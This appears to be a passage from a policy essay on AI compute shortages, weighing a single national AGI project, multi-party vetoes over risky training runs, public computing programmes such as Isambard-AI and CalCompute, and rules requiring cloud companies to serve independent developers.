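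Davidson and colleagues recommend preparations that don't depend on the number of developers. Companies could instruct their models not to help anyone seize power illegally, and outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties. Governments could ensure no single official controls military AI. Giving several institutions access to the strongest models would also help, though in a shortage somebody would have to set aside chips to provide that access.

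### A single national project

A severe shortage could encourage a government to combine its country's developers. At the end of 2025 the five leading American developers together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone, and about three times as much as all of China. A single project could use all five companies' chips without repeating the same experiments at each company.

In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take over the most advanced AI work, and argued that private startups couldn't protect it from foreign spies. That November, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme to develop artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

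The safety argument for a single project is that it wouldn't have to race other American laboratories. In Gan's race model, most of the extra danger disappears only when laboratories stop competing altogether. The project could also use part of its lead over China to run safety tests, and the government could concentrate its security staff in fewer places.

Hadshar and Davidson examined these claims for Forethought in 2024 and tentatively opposed a single Western project. They thought its effect on racing was unclear, because it would end competition among Western companies but might lead China to speed up its own work. The effect on security was also uncertain, because one project would be easier to guard but would attract more determined spies. Their main objection was that it would concentrate too much power and remove the checks that rival companies provide.

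A single project might also provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rival states would see an American Manhattan Project for AI as a threat and might sabotage it. Similarly, in the Intelligence Rising games, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner.

Supporters can answer that elected officials would at least control a national project, while nobody elects the head of an AI company. A legislature could set the project's budget and appoint inspectors. How much this reassures people depends on how much they trust the government, especially if their greatest fear is that a president would misuse the project.

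Sastry and colleagues describe a system in which several parties would each hold a vote or veto over the riskiest training runs, so that none could start one alone. Too many vetoes could block useful work, and everyone with a vote would need to know sensitive details. The system might preserve some of the checks that disappear when developers merge, but the parties would have to be independent.

### Public computing power

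Public computing programmes could help universities and small laboratories through a shortage. The United States began piloting its National AI Research Resource in 2024, and New York is building Empire AI, a shared system for its universities. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100.

Isambard-AI is large for a university system but has about 0.3% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. On Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, it would need almost two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, even if nobody else used it. Although it can support important research on existing models, it is too small to give Britain an independent frontier developer.

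California's plan is much less advanced. Senate Bill 53 provides for a group to design CalCompute, a public computing system that would preferably belong to the University of California. The group must submit its plan by January 2027 and then disband. Even this planning depends on separate funding, and the law includes no money for chips.

Programmes that own chips can continue much as before in a shortage, but those that give researchers money to rent chips can fund less computing if rental prices rise. A grant that would have rented 1,000 H100s for a year in October 2025 would have rented only about 720 at March 2026 prices.

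A larger programme could buy compute in advance and reserve it for work that companies have little reason to support. Renting 100,000 H100s for a year would cost about $2.1 billion at March 2026 prices. That would have been less than 1% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, so it would have little effect on the largest developers. But if the government bought the compute during a shortage, it would compete with the startups it hoped to protect. It would do better to sign contracts before a shortage or help pay for new data centres.

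### Making cloud companies share

A government could also require cloud companies to serve independent developers on fair terms. In 1996, the US energy regulator similarly made the owners of power lines carry competitors' electricity on the same terms as their own. An equivalent rule for AI could stop a cloud company from cancelling a rival's contract to free up chips for its own models.

Equal treatment is hard to define when there isn't enough computing power for everyone. Cutting every laboratory's supply by the same percentage could leave small ones with too little to train a useful model, so a guaranteed minimum would protect them better. The government would then have to decide who qualified for the minimum and stop large companies from claiming it through subsidiaries.

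The European Union's Data Act gives customers the right to move their data and software to another cloud and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. This should weaken cloud companies' hold on developers in normal times, but it helps much less in a shortage, because developers can't easily switch if no other cloud has spare capacity.

Requiring cloud companies to rent out a reserved share cheaply could also weaken the incentive to build new data centres. The government could avoid much of this by paying the market price and choosing the users itself. Reserving 1% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025 would provide 120,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents. That could support dozens of research groups and several small developers, but is about a tenth of what Anthropic alone was using.

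Public money would probably do more to improve scrutiny of frontier developers than to increase competition among them. With a few thousand chips and a legal right to test the leading models, many independent researchers could check the companies' claims. Keeping even one more developer at the frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips, and more each year.
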